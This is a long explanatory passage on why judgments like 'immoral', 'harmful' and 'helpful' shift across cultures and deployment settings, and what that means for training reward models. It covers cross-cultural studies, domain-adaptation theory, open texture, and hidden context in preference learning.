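The two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80 between their average ratings. Different beliefs about the consequences of killing or spitting therefore can't explain much of the result. A more lenient standard for killing can't explain it either, since the students in Beijing also condemned killing. The best explanation is that *bu daode* and "immoral" express different concepts, which apply to different groups of wrong acts.

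Students in Hong Kong answered in written Chinese, using the same term as in Beijing, but their answers fell about halfway between the Beijing and Western ones. On average across behaviours, the share of students who called a behaviour immoral differed by 15 percentage points between Hong Kong and Beijing, 14 between Hong Kong and the West, and 26 between Beijing and the West. A translator who checks only that the word is correct would miss the difference between the two Chinese-speaking populations.

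Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked for a better translation. They asked people in the United States, China and Lithuania to list either immoral or "uncultured" behaviours. The ten most common items on the two American lists had only one in common, which was stealing. The two Lithuanian lists shared three items, and the two Chinese lists shared seven. The researchers then tried two other Chinese terms, with these results:

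| Term | Rough translation | Behaviours people listed most often |
|---|---|---|
| "Immoral" (US) | | killing (82%), stealing (78%), cheating (42%) |
| *Bu daode* | immoral | being loud in public (49%), littering (47%), spitting (42%) |
| *Bu wenming* | uncultured | spitting (68%), littering (68%), being loud in public (58%) |
| *Bu lunli* | unethical | insulting (25%), fighting or hitting (23%) |
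| *Bu hefa* | illegal | stealing (88%), raping (40%), killing (33%) |

The list for *bu hefa* comes closest to the American list, sharing four of the top ten items, but *bu hefa* is a legal term. Dranseika and colleagues conclude that none of the Chinese terms adequately translates "immoral". The samples were small, with about 50 to 65 people per list, and in the first comparison the Americans were mostly older than the Chinese participants. Sample size and age are unlikely to explain why 49 of 60 Americans listed killing under "immoral" but only one of 57 Chinese participants listed it under *bu daode*.

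Suppose a company asked raters in Vancouver and Beijing to mark immoral responses, using the dictionary translation of "immoral" in Beijing. A reward model trained on the Beijing labels could penalise rudeness more than violence, even though raters in both cities would probably agree that violence is more harmful. Asking about harm directly would avoid much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. A correlation between average ratings shows only that two groups rank behaviours similarly, and a harm classifier also depends on where each group thinks harm begins.

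### The word and the judgment in Mongolia

Mongolian had no word for morality before the Soviet period, when *yos surtakhuun* came into use as a translation of the European term. *Yos* covers rules, customs and etiquette, including how to enter a tent or hold a bowl, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught". Berniūnas asked 95 people, mainly students at the National University of Mongolia, to list behaviours that either had or lacked *yos surtakhuun*.

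Respect was the most common item on the positive lists (41% of people included it). Disrespect was the most common on the negative lists (33%), followed by lying (16%), and only two people mentioned killing. Berniūnas concludes that "moral" is a culturally biased term that researchers should not use in cross-cultural studies. The lists averaged only three items, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire, so a missing item is weak evidence that people would not apply the term to it.

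An earlier study, *Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, 2016), reached a different result because it did not depend on the translated word. It counted an act as a moral violation if Mongolian participants treated it as wrong regardless of where it happens or what an authority permits. By this test, participants moralised all five domains in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's classification: harm, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity. Mongolians may therefore regard harming people as seriously wrong without thinking of it first when they hear *yos surtakhuun*. Together, the studies suggest that the word differs from "moral" more than the underlying judgments do.

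### Comparing how people use translated words

Researchers can compare how words are used in large collections of text, which lets them study more words than they could with surveys. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compares 1,010 meanings in 41 languages using word embeddings. These are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which a word occurs, so words with similar uses have similar lists.

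To compare a word with its translation, the researchers found the word's closest neighbours in the first language, translated them and measured how similar these translations were to the translation of the original word. In English, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful", 0.53 to "love" and 0.51 to "delicate". The French translations of these neighbours have similarities of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to *beau*. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities, repeated the process from French to English and averaged the two results to get the pair's alignment.

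Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Sad" scored 0.32 and "feather" only 0.12. For comparison, English words had an average alignment of 0.53 when the same words were compared between two different collections of text. Concrete words did not align better than abstract ones, but *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that concrete meanings vary less across 35 languages. If Lewis et al. are right, evaluative words should be among the harder ones to translate, because most of them are abstract.

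Thompson and colleagues also compared societies on 92 cultural traits unrelated to language. They found that word meanings aligned more closely between more similar societies, even after controlling for geographical distance and shared linguistic ancestry.

The measure is only a rough guide to meaning, as its correlation with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English words are was 0.33. It also can't distinguish a difference in concept from a difference in the standards for applying it. If Hare is right that the criteria for calling something good are not part of the word's meaning, the islanders' word for "good" would appear near words for scalps and the missionary's near words for meekness, so the two would align poorly even though they mean the same thing.

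### Culture and individual differences in safety ratings

People within every culture also differ in how they rate the safety of text or images, so a fair estimate of culture's influence has to allow for individual differences. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that recorded where raters came from, their age and their gender, and found eight among 1,062 candidates. The tasks included judging chatbot conversations, generated images and offensive comments.

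The researchers assigned raters to cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey and related histories. They then modelled each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater effect + item effect + remainder

The rater effect is a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and the item effect is how unsafe people generally find the item. If culture explains why some raters are stricter than others, adding each rater's cultural zone to the model should reduce the variance of the rater effects.

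Cultural zone accounted for about 5% of the variation in raters' general strictness on average. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity also accounted for about 5%. When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zone to a model that already included these demographics, it reduced the variation by a further 4.6% on average, and the improvement was statistically significant in six of the eight datasets. Cultural zone therefore has an effect separate from these demographics, but it leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained.

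Cultural zone explains an even smaller share of all disagreement. Suppose that, for ratings of the same item, the rater effects have a variance of 2 and the remainder a variance of 4. If cultural zone explains 5% of the rater variance, it explains 0.1 of the total variance of 6, or less than 2%. The remainder includes cases where a usually lenient rater objects strongly to one item.

The average also depends heavily on one dataset, in which the reduction was 18%. The average for the other seven is about 3%. In the dataset with the 18% reduction, raters from different cultures judged different images, which makes it harder to separate the effect of culture from that of the images. But zones are a crude measure of culture. The zone called Latin America includes the Philippines, and zones don't capture differences within a country, so a finer measure might explain more.

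A small average effect can hide large differences on particular items. To look for these, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups, according to whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they put more emphasis on survival or self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability H that most people in a group would call it unsafe. They then calculated a score for each group:

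score = H for this group × (1 − H) for each of the other groups

An item counted as culturally sensitive if exactly one group scored above 0.5. Developers who left out raters from that group would probably label the item safe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive, and the share fell to about 3% with a stricter threshold of 0.7.

Some of these items may have been labelled culturally sensitive by chance, because the method accepts groups with as few as three raters. Suppose people in each of two cultures are split 50/50 on an item, and three raters from each culture judge it. The researchers' formula would label the item culturally sensitive about 22% of the time, even though the cultures do not differ. This example does not show how many of the 10% are false positives, because most items divide people less evenly and many had more raters.

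One of the items is an online comment expressing disgust at how long the Roman Catholic Church is taking to change. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries marked it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. The five may have understood "offensive" to cover any disrespect towards religion, which would be a difference in concept. Or they may have meant the same thing by the word as the other raters but applied a lower threshold to insults to a church, or believed such comments lead to hostility against Catholics. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask raters for separate judgments of disrespect and likely harm, as Buchtel and colleagues asked about incivility and harmfulness alongside immorality.

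## Three ways a learned judgment can fail in a new setting

Suppose a reward model trained on a public chatbot's preference pairs orders 90% of new pairs from the chatbot correctly, but only 70% of pairs from a hospital. The model may misread the hospital's abbreviations, which is a typical result of covariate shift. The nurses may prefer different answers than the chatbot's raters did, which is concept shift. Or hospital staff may ask questions so new that nobody has a settled view of the right answer. Machine learning has no standard name for this third problem, but philosophers have studied it as "open texture".

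### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let X stand for everything the model receives, here a prompt and two responses, and let Y stand for the verdict on which response is better. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) gives the probability of each verdict on a given input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The pictures change, but a cat is still a cat. For a source domain S and a target domain T, *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the definition as:

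P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X), but P_S(Y | X) = P_T(Y | X)

Under concept shift, P_S(Y | X) ≠ P_T(Y | X), so the same input calls for different verdicts in the source setting S and the target setting T. Some definitions also require the distribution of inputs, P(X), to stay the same, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that it can change too.

In the medicine example, nurses might write "q6h PRN" where the public would write "every six hours if needed". If both groups would choose the same answer once they understood the question, the difference is covariate shift. Suppose instead that both groups judge the same question with the same two answers, and 95% of nurses but 40% of the chatbot's raters prefer the detailed answer to the referral. This is concept shift, and rewriting the abbreviations would not remove it.

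Concept shift can occur even when the concept, in the philosophers' sense, stays the same. Hare's missionary and islanders mean the same thing by "good" but commend different people, so a move from one to the other is concept shift. Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on what the input X contains. If X records whether a question came from a hospital, then a question from a hospital and the same question from elsewhere are different inputs, and their different verdicts do not conflict.

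Covariate shift can lower accuracy even though no correct verdict changes. According to *Shift Happens* (2021), this can happen unless the classifier already makes the best possible prediction on every input. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions in plain language and 60% of questions with abbreviations. It will be right on 88.5% of the chatbot's questions if 5% of them contain abbreviations, but on only 66% of the hospital's questions if 80% of them do.

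Small changes in wording can make a reward model misjudge a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability as a reversal of the model's preference after a change that preserves the meaning of a prompt or response. The correct verdict stays the same by definition, so every such reversal is a failure of recognition.

Reinforcement learning also creates covariate shift by itself, because it changes the responses that the reward model has to score. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a limit on the resulting error from the reward model's error on its training data and a coefficient for how far the chatbot's responses have moved from those data. If flattering replies make up 1% of the reward model's training data but 30% of the chatbot's output after training, a mistake about flattery affects 30 times as large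 a share of the responses.

Developers can often reduce covariate shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target, if the source data contain enough of them. Concept shift is harder to repair. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the correct verdicts, so the model needs new information about those verdicts, such as freshly labelled examples.

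### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on a model's error in a new domain. Their theorem covers models that choose between two labels, and a reward model does this when it picks the higher-scoring response in a pair. Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

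Source error is the share of source inputs that the model gets wrong. The quantity d measures how distinguishable the two sets of inputs are to a class of models, such as all possible settings of one neural network's weights. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of models, is ½d. For example, "choose the sharper thing" and "choose the thing that better serves its purpose" never disagreed about the pairs of kitchen knives. If they disagree about 30% of pairs of umbrellas, ½d is at least 0.30.

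Developers can estimate d without any verdicts by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Strictly, the classifier has to be one that marks where two models in the class disagree. If the best such classifier mislabels 40% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs, ½d is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it makes no mistakes, ½d is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model in the class can reach. Call the model that reaches it the joint model. The proof of the bound has three steps:

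1. The trained model's target error is at most the joint model's target error plus the rate at which the two models disagree on target inputs.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source inputs plus ½d.
3. Their rate of disagreement on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these gives the bound, because the joint model's two errors sum to λ. If the source error is 0.10, ½d is 0.08 and λ is 0.04, the target error is at most 0.22.

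Now suppose that the hospital and the chatbot receive the same inputs equally often, but their correct verdicts differ on 20% of them. No classifier can tell which domain an input came from, so d is 0. A model that receives only these inputs gives one verdict on each, so it is wrong in at least one domain on every disputed input. Its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 0.20, so λ is at least 0.20 for any class of models. A model that learns the chatbot's verdicts perfectly is wrong on 20% of the hospital's pairs, and training it on more pairs from the chatbot would not reduce that error.

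Including the domain in the input removes this limit. A model can then give one verdict for "hospital" and another for "chatbot", so λ can fall to 0. But the domain name also makes the two sets of inputs perfectly distinguishable, so ½d rises to 1 for a flexible class of models. The bound then gives no guarantee for a model trained only on the chatbot's pairs, where the word "hospital" never appears with a verdict.

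Ben-David and colleagues expected the correct verdicts to differ little between settings in practice. One of their examples is a spam filter, where they assumed that users mostly agree about what is spam. It is less safe to assume that people agree about what is "harmful" or "immoral".

However, a high λ does not prove that the verdicts differ. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), λ is 0 if the domains share a labelling rule and the class of models contains that rule. If the class is too simple to contain the rule, λ can be high even when the verdicts agree. Large neural networks are more likely to be too flexible than too simple. They can often tell two datasets apart by style alone, which pushes ½d towards 1 and makes the bound too loose to predict an error rate.

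The bound still helps show which repairs can work. Some methods train a model to represent source and target inputs in similar ways, which lowers d. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that this may not be enough when no model has a low error on both domains. Target labels help more directly. Ben-David and colleagues consider training on a weighted average of the source and target errors, with weight α on the target. This average differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the example with 20% disagreement, that limit falls from 0.20 with no weight on the target to 0.04 with α = 0.8. But a high α relies heavily on what may be a small number of target labels.

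### Which comparisons the training data contain

The adaptation bound treats each preference pair as a single input, but a reward model scores each response separately. What it can learn therefore depends on which responses raters compared. Suppose raters compared detailed medical answers with other detailed answers, and referrals with other referrals, but never a detailed answer with a referral. Adding 5 to the score of every detailed answer would leave every prediction about the training pairs unchanged, so the data can't show whether a detailed answer is better than a referral, however many such pairs there are.

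Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show mathematically in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the raters' choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If no set of scores can reproduce those probabilities, as when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, some error remains even with unlimited data.

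Whether a reward model ranks two new responses correctly depends on the margin, which is the difference between their true scores, and on the error in the model's estimate of that margin. If the true margin is 0.4, an error of 0.3 leaves the ranking correct, but an error of 0.5 in the wrong direction reverses it.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. For two possible scoring functions f and g, it compares how much they differ on the training comparisons with how much they differ on the test responses:

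connectivity = lowest possible value of (average of [Δf − Δg]² on training pairs ÷ variance of f − g on test responses)

Here Δf is the difference between the scores f gives to the two responses in a pair, and the variance is the average over prompts. Low connectivity means two scoring functions can look almost the same on the training pairs but differ on the test. In the example with detailed answers and referrals, connectivity is 0.

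Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with known scores. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were large enough.

They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. HH-RLHF is Bai and colleagues' public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, SHP comes from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. A fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, converted the text into numbers, and training adjusted only the final scoring weights. They tested all four reward models on one shared set of UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had labeled.

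| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets with many safety comparisons, despite having smaller margins, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins. Connectivity and margins don't explain every result, since HH-RLHF has higher connectivity and larger margins than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but even if it is, four datasets can't establish a general rule.

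Concept shift may also explain the low scores of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Raters who put safety first may have disagreed with the reward model that supplied the test verdicts about which response was better. Connectivity cannot detect this disagreement because it depends on which responses appear together, not on which one won. Better coverage would not correct it.

### Cases without a settled verdict

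Both kinds of shift presuppose that each input in the target domain has a correct verdict, or at least a stable distribution of verdicts. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that a word's use may leave some cases undecided. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined an animal that seems to be a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The way people have used the word "cat" so far does not settle whether this animal is one.

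Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They can't remove open texture this way because they don't know in advance where the doubt will arise. Shapiro and Roberts cite Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". The word was clear enough while the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who gave birth. Once technology separated these roles, the question of which woman was the real mother no longer had a definite answer.

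"Helpful" may have similar gaps. People usually assume that somebody reads an answer and benefits from it directly. Suppose a program that orders medicines for a care home sends a chatbot a question about a dose, and nobody reads the reply. The answer could serve the program's immediate task, the manager's budget or the residents' health, and the usual idea of helping the person who asked may not determine which of these counts as helpful.

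Shapiro and Roberts describe several ways a community can respond to such a case. It can decide whether the word applies, let the word's use vary by context, or introduce new terms such as "gestational mother". A developer who writes a rule for the care home is making this kind of decision. If raters then follow the rule, their agreement shows that the rule is clear, not that "helpful" always meant this.

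*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not adequately separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The objection matters here because a case may have a correct verdict that nobody has yet discovered. If researchers don't know whether a new drug interacts with another, more evidence can settle which answer is safer, but whom "helpful" refers to in the care home's program is a question about meaning that more evidence about the program would not settle.

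A word can also become ambiguous in cases that are unusual only in being extreme. *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) begins with grip strength and arm strength, which are closely correlated. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 in a group of 1,000 people, and both follow a bell curve. The strongest arm will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. That person's expected grip strength is 0.9 × 3.2, or about 2.9 standard deviations above average, while the best grip in the group will be about 3.2. The strongest arm and the strongest grip therefore probably belong to different people, and it is unclear which of them is "the strongest".

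Alexander thinks "happy" works the same way. In surveys, Scandinavian countries rank highest on how people rate their lives, Latin American countries on positive emotions, and African countries on whether people find life meaningful. A child who learns the word from a contented millionaire and a prisoner in constant pain has examples that fit all three criteria. Two people could learn different criteria from such examples and agree on 99.9% of ordinary questions without noticing the difference.

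Alexander extends the argument to morality. A utilitarian and a religious believer both approve of giving to charity, but they would remake the universe very differently. He admits that this goes beyond the comparison with strength, because the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, whereas the believer might find a universe full of creatures in drugged bliss abominable.

Developers select or train for the highest reward model scores, which makes extreme cases more common. In ordinary medical answers, reassuring and informing the user may go together, but training for ever higher scores might produce an answer that reassures the user completely and leaves out a serious risk. Most people would call that answer bad, so the model's high score is an error. If people disagree about how much distress a fuller explanation is worth, there may be no agreed judgment for the score to match.

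Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the more general case in which categories that work in one model of the world break down in another. His *"Generalised" models* gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences are strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia existed, such a person could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia together. After it broke up, these loyalties conflicted, and the person's earlier choices had not shown which mattered most.

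Armstrong gives the example of a reward function for a factory that sorts smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs. On the training examples, rewarding redness, cube shape or smoothness produces the same scores, as does any weighted average of the three. These rewards produce different scores for a furry red cube. Armstrong suggests that a system should look for such differences between reasonable extensions of its reward and, when it finds one, act cautiously or ask a human.

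People can have a clear verdict even when possible rewards disagree. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs might use either colour or shape, and these rules disagree about a white cat. Everyone knows that it is a cat, so one more label would correct the classifier. The factory, however, may have to decide what its categories are for before it can label the furry red cube. Armstrong separates these cases because human feedback is enough for the white cat, while a case that people find ambiguous also needs a way to resolve the ambiguity.

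### Finding the cause of a fall in accuracy

Return to the reward model whose accuracy falls from 90% on the chatbot to 70% in the hospital. Each of the following would produce exactly that fall:

- **Covariate shift.** Two-thirds of the hospital's pairs are of an unfamiliar kind on which the model is only 60% accurate.
- **Concept shift.** The model predicts the chatbot raters' verdicts as well as before, but nurses reverse 25% of those verdicts.
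- **No settled verdict.** Half of the pairs have labels that are no better than coin tosses.

Real datasets usually differ in several ways at once, so Le and colleagues do not attribute the loss of accuracy in their tests to any single cause. Much of the loss remained when they trained on the original labels instead of a weaker model's predictions, so poor training labels were not the main cause. A training method that used no target labels, and so could not have taught the model a new standard, improved accuracy on many of the targets. At least part of the original loss was therefore probably a failure of recognition.

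Three further measurements help distinguish the causes. The table shows the results each cause would produce if it acted alone and the models had enough data.

| Cause | Model trained on the target | Both groups of raters judge the same items | One model trained on both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Accurate on the target | The groups agree | Accurate on both |
| Concept shift | Accurate on the target | Each group agrees internally, but the groups differ | Wrong on disputed items in at least one domain, unless the input names the domain |
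| No settled verdict | Inaccurate on the unsettled items | Raters within the target group split | Inaccurate on the unsettled items |

Training a new model on data from the target setting tests whether the verdicts there can be predicted from the input. If the new model reaches 90% accuracy on hospital pairs it hasn't seen, random labels don't explain the original model's 70%. Either covariate shift or concept shift still could, because the nurses' verdicts are predictable in both cases. If the new model also stays near 70%, the nurses may have no settled verdicts, but the model may also have had too little data, or the nurses may have known something the input leaves out.

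The most direct test for concept shift is to collect new labels from nurses and chatbot raters on the same pairs, with several people from each group judging each pair. Researchers then have to compare agreement between the groups with agreement within them, since raters in the same group also disagree. If two raters from the same group agree on 80% of pairs, but a nurse and a chatbot rater agree on only 60%, the groups probably have different standards or understand the question differently. If agreement is 60% both within and between the groups, there is no sign of a difference between them, and the pairs may be vague, unsettled or hard to judge.

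When researchers can't collect new labels, they can sometimes make a similar comparison with existing ones. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, train a classifier to tell the domains apart and give most weight to inputs that could plausibly have come from either. On these shared inputs, they compare the model's error under source verdicts with its error under target verdicts. The total change in error then splits into three parts:

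target error − source error = (A − source error) + (B − A) + (target error − B)

A is the error on shared inputs measured against source verdicts, and B is the error on the same inputs measured against target verdicts. Suppose the source error is 10%, A is 13%, B is 26% and the target error is 30%. The error rises by 20 percentage points from source to target. Of these, 3 come from a greater share of familiar but difficult inputs, 13 from changed verdicts and 4 from inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

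Cai and colleagues recommend a different repair for each part. Developers can reweight the source data if difficult inputs have become more common, and collect new kinds of input if the model does badly on unfamiliar ones. If the verdicts have changed, they may need labels from the new setting or additional input features that explain the change. In Cai and colleagues' example, a model predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland. If people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states, reweighting the West Virginia data to match Maryland's population will not correct the predictions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) makes the same point about language models that simulate consumers. Reweighting can correct for too many young city dwellers in a simulated panel, but not for a model that overstates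 how much they want to buy.

This method works only where the domains overlap. If the hospital has a different standard for intravenous drugs but the chatbot never receives questions about them, the method counts the resulting errors as errors on unfamiliar inputs. Both groups would have to label the same questions about these drugs to reveal the difference in standard.

Training one model on both domains gives an estimate of λ. Suppose separate models each have an error of 10% in their own domain, but a combined model has an error of 20% in both. The training data from the two domains may contain conflicting verdicts, or the combined model may be too small to learn both tasks. If marking each input with its domain, "hospital" or "chatbot", brings both errors back to 10%, conflicting verdicts are the better explanation.

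A combined model that does well on both domains may have learned a standard that both share, or it may have recognised the hospital's questions from their abbreviations and applied a separate standard to them. Researchers can tell which by testing it on identically worded questions that both groups have judged. Where the groups disagree, a model that sees only the wording cannot match both verdicts.

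## Context missing from the judgments, and what supplying it achieves

Raters who judge an answer about a drug dose may imagine that a nurse or an anonymous stranger asked the question, but the reward model does not receive that information. Developers can add the missing facts to the model's input or write down the standard that applies. Both repairs assume that a feature such as detail can improve one answer and worsen another. Philosophers have debated this assumption as a question about reasons.

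### Features that count both for and against

Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for a person who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks the appearance is then no evidence at all for red, rather than evidence outweighed by something stronger.

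Dancy holds that reasons for action vary in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favour for someone protesting an intrusive law. Wiping a person's brow is considerate, but Dancy denies that this gives anyone a reason to wipe a torturer's brow. Guarini's contributory standards did not allow such reversals.

The standard reply from generalists, who think that moral judgment depends on principles, is that a reason seems to reverse only because nobody has stated it in full. Suppose someone objects that a promise to do something immoral gives no reason to do it. The generalist can say that the real reason is "I promised, and the act is not immoral". If the next objection is about a promise made under threat, the generalist adds "and nobody forced me to promise". On this view, the complete reason would count the same way everywhere.

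Dancy answers that the additions are not reasons. The promise counts in favour of the act, whereas the absence of a threat only enables the promise to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) names several philosophers who nevertheless treat reasons and enabling conditions as parts of one "whole" reason. It also reports a worry that such large reasons may hardly ever recur from one case to the next.

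For a learner, it makes little difference whether a condition is part of the reason or only enables it. The learner needs the condition in its input either way. Let "detail" be 1 for an answer that gives the dose and 0 for a referral to a pharmacist, and let "hospital" be 1 in a hospital and 0 elsewhere. The following rule makes detail worth +1 in the hospital and −10 elsewhere:

score = −10 × detail + 11 × detail × hospital

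A model that has no input for whether the context is a hospital must give detail the same weight in every context. The rule also shows that holism is compatible with principles, because detail switches between counting for and against a response in a regular way. Generalists have made the same point against Dancy.

In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) objects that Dancy's examples involve only reasons that are not ultimate. He finds it hard to see some considerations as variable, such as the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being. On this view, detail in an answer matters only because of its effects on people, and the value of those effects might never reverse. Even if this is right about ethics, reward models still have to estimate an answer's effects, which depend on who is reading.

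In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply a related distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgment basic if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues argue that many preference pairs, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments. The better answer may depend on the user's education if the question is technical, or on where the user lives if it is about etiquette.

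Raters could check a verdict by asking whether another fact about the user would reverse it. Such a fact could reverse "The detailed answer is better than the referral." It is less likely to reverse "The answer with the correct dose is better than the one with the wrong dose," though a novelist writing about a medical error might want the wrong dose. The label on a preference pair doesn't record this difference.

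### What training does with hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as any information that affects raters' choices but is not in the model's input, including the rater's identity, income and goal, and the question they were answering. In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

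The researchers proved that training on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning against the other responses:

Borda count of a = average over responses b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can learn any set of scores. With only two responses, the one that wins more often gets the higher score.

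Suppose the detailed answer is better than the referral by 1 in 70% of contexts and worse by 10 in the other 30%. Its average advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so on average the referral is much better. If raters always picked the better answer for the context they had in mind, the detailed answer would win 70% of the comparisons. Real raters are less reliable when the difference is small. If the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices within each context, the detailed answer wins this share:

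0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−10) ≈ 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.51

The reward model therefore scores the detailed answer slightly higher, by about 0.05. Each comparison records only which answer won, so the size of a large loss hardly affects the score. If the detailed answer were worse by 100 instead of 10 in the bad contexts, its average advantage would fall to −29.3, but it would still win 51% of the time.

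Suppose developers use the model where the two kinds of context are equally common. The detailed answer then has an average advantage of −4.5 and would win only about 37% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of −0.55. The model's stored difference of +0.05 has the wrong sign by either measure.

Only the mix of contexts differs here, and people's judgments within each context stay the same. For a model that does not receive the context, this is still concept shift.

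With more than two responses, a response's score also depends on which others raters compared it with. Suppose the choices are a detailed answer, a short answer with a warning, and a referral. Raters rank them in that order in 60% of contexts. In the other 40%, they rank the short answer first, the referral second and the detailed answer last.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
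| Detailed answer | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Short answer with a warning | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Referral | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The short answer gets the highest score, even though 60% of raters prefer the detailed answer to it. If the data had not included referrals, the detailed answer would have scored highest. Borda count thus violates one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, that the ranking of two answers depends only on how raters rank those two. It also gives raters a motive to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

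Changing the training method would not fully solve the problem if comparisons were the only data. Suppose that raters always choose the better answer for their context and the detailed answer wins 70% of the time. If it is better by 1 in those contexts and worse by 10 in the rest, the average difference is −2.3. If it is worse by only 1 in the rest, the average difference is +0.4, but the comparison data are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. They also proved that if the effects of hidden context are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the learned order matches the order of averages. The dose example does not meet the same-distribution condition because context matters much more for the detailed answer than for the referral.

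They then studied a real case, using Bai and colleagues' public dataset. Half of the labels mark the more helpful response and half the more harmless one, but a model trained on both halves is not given the criterion used for each label. The researchers tested three reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

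| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures. To detect such conflicts, the researchers trained models that estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary combined model's.

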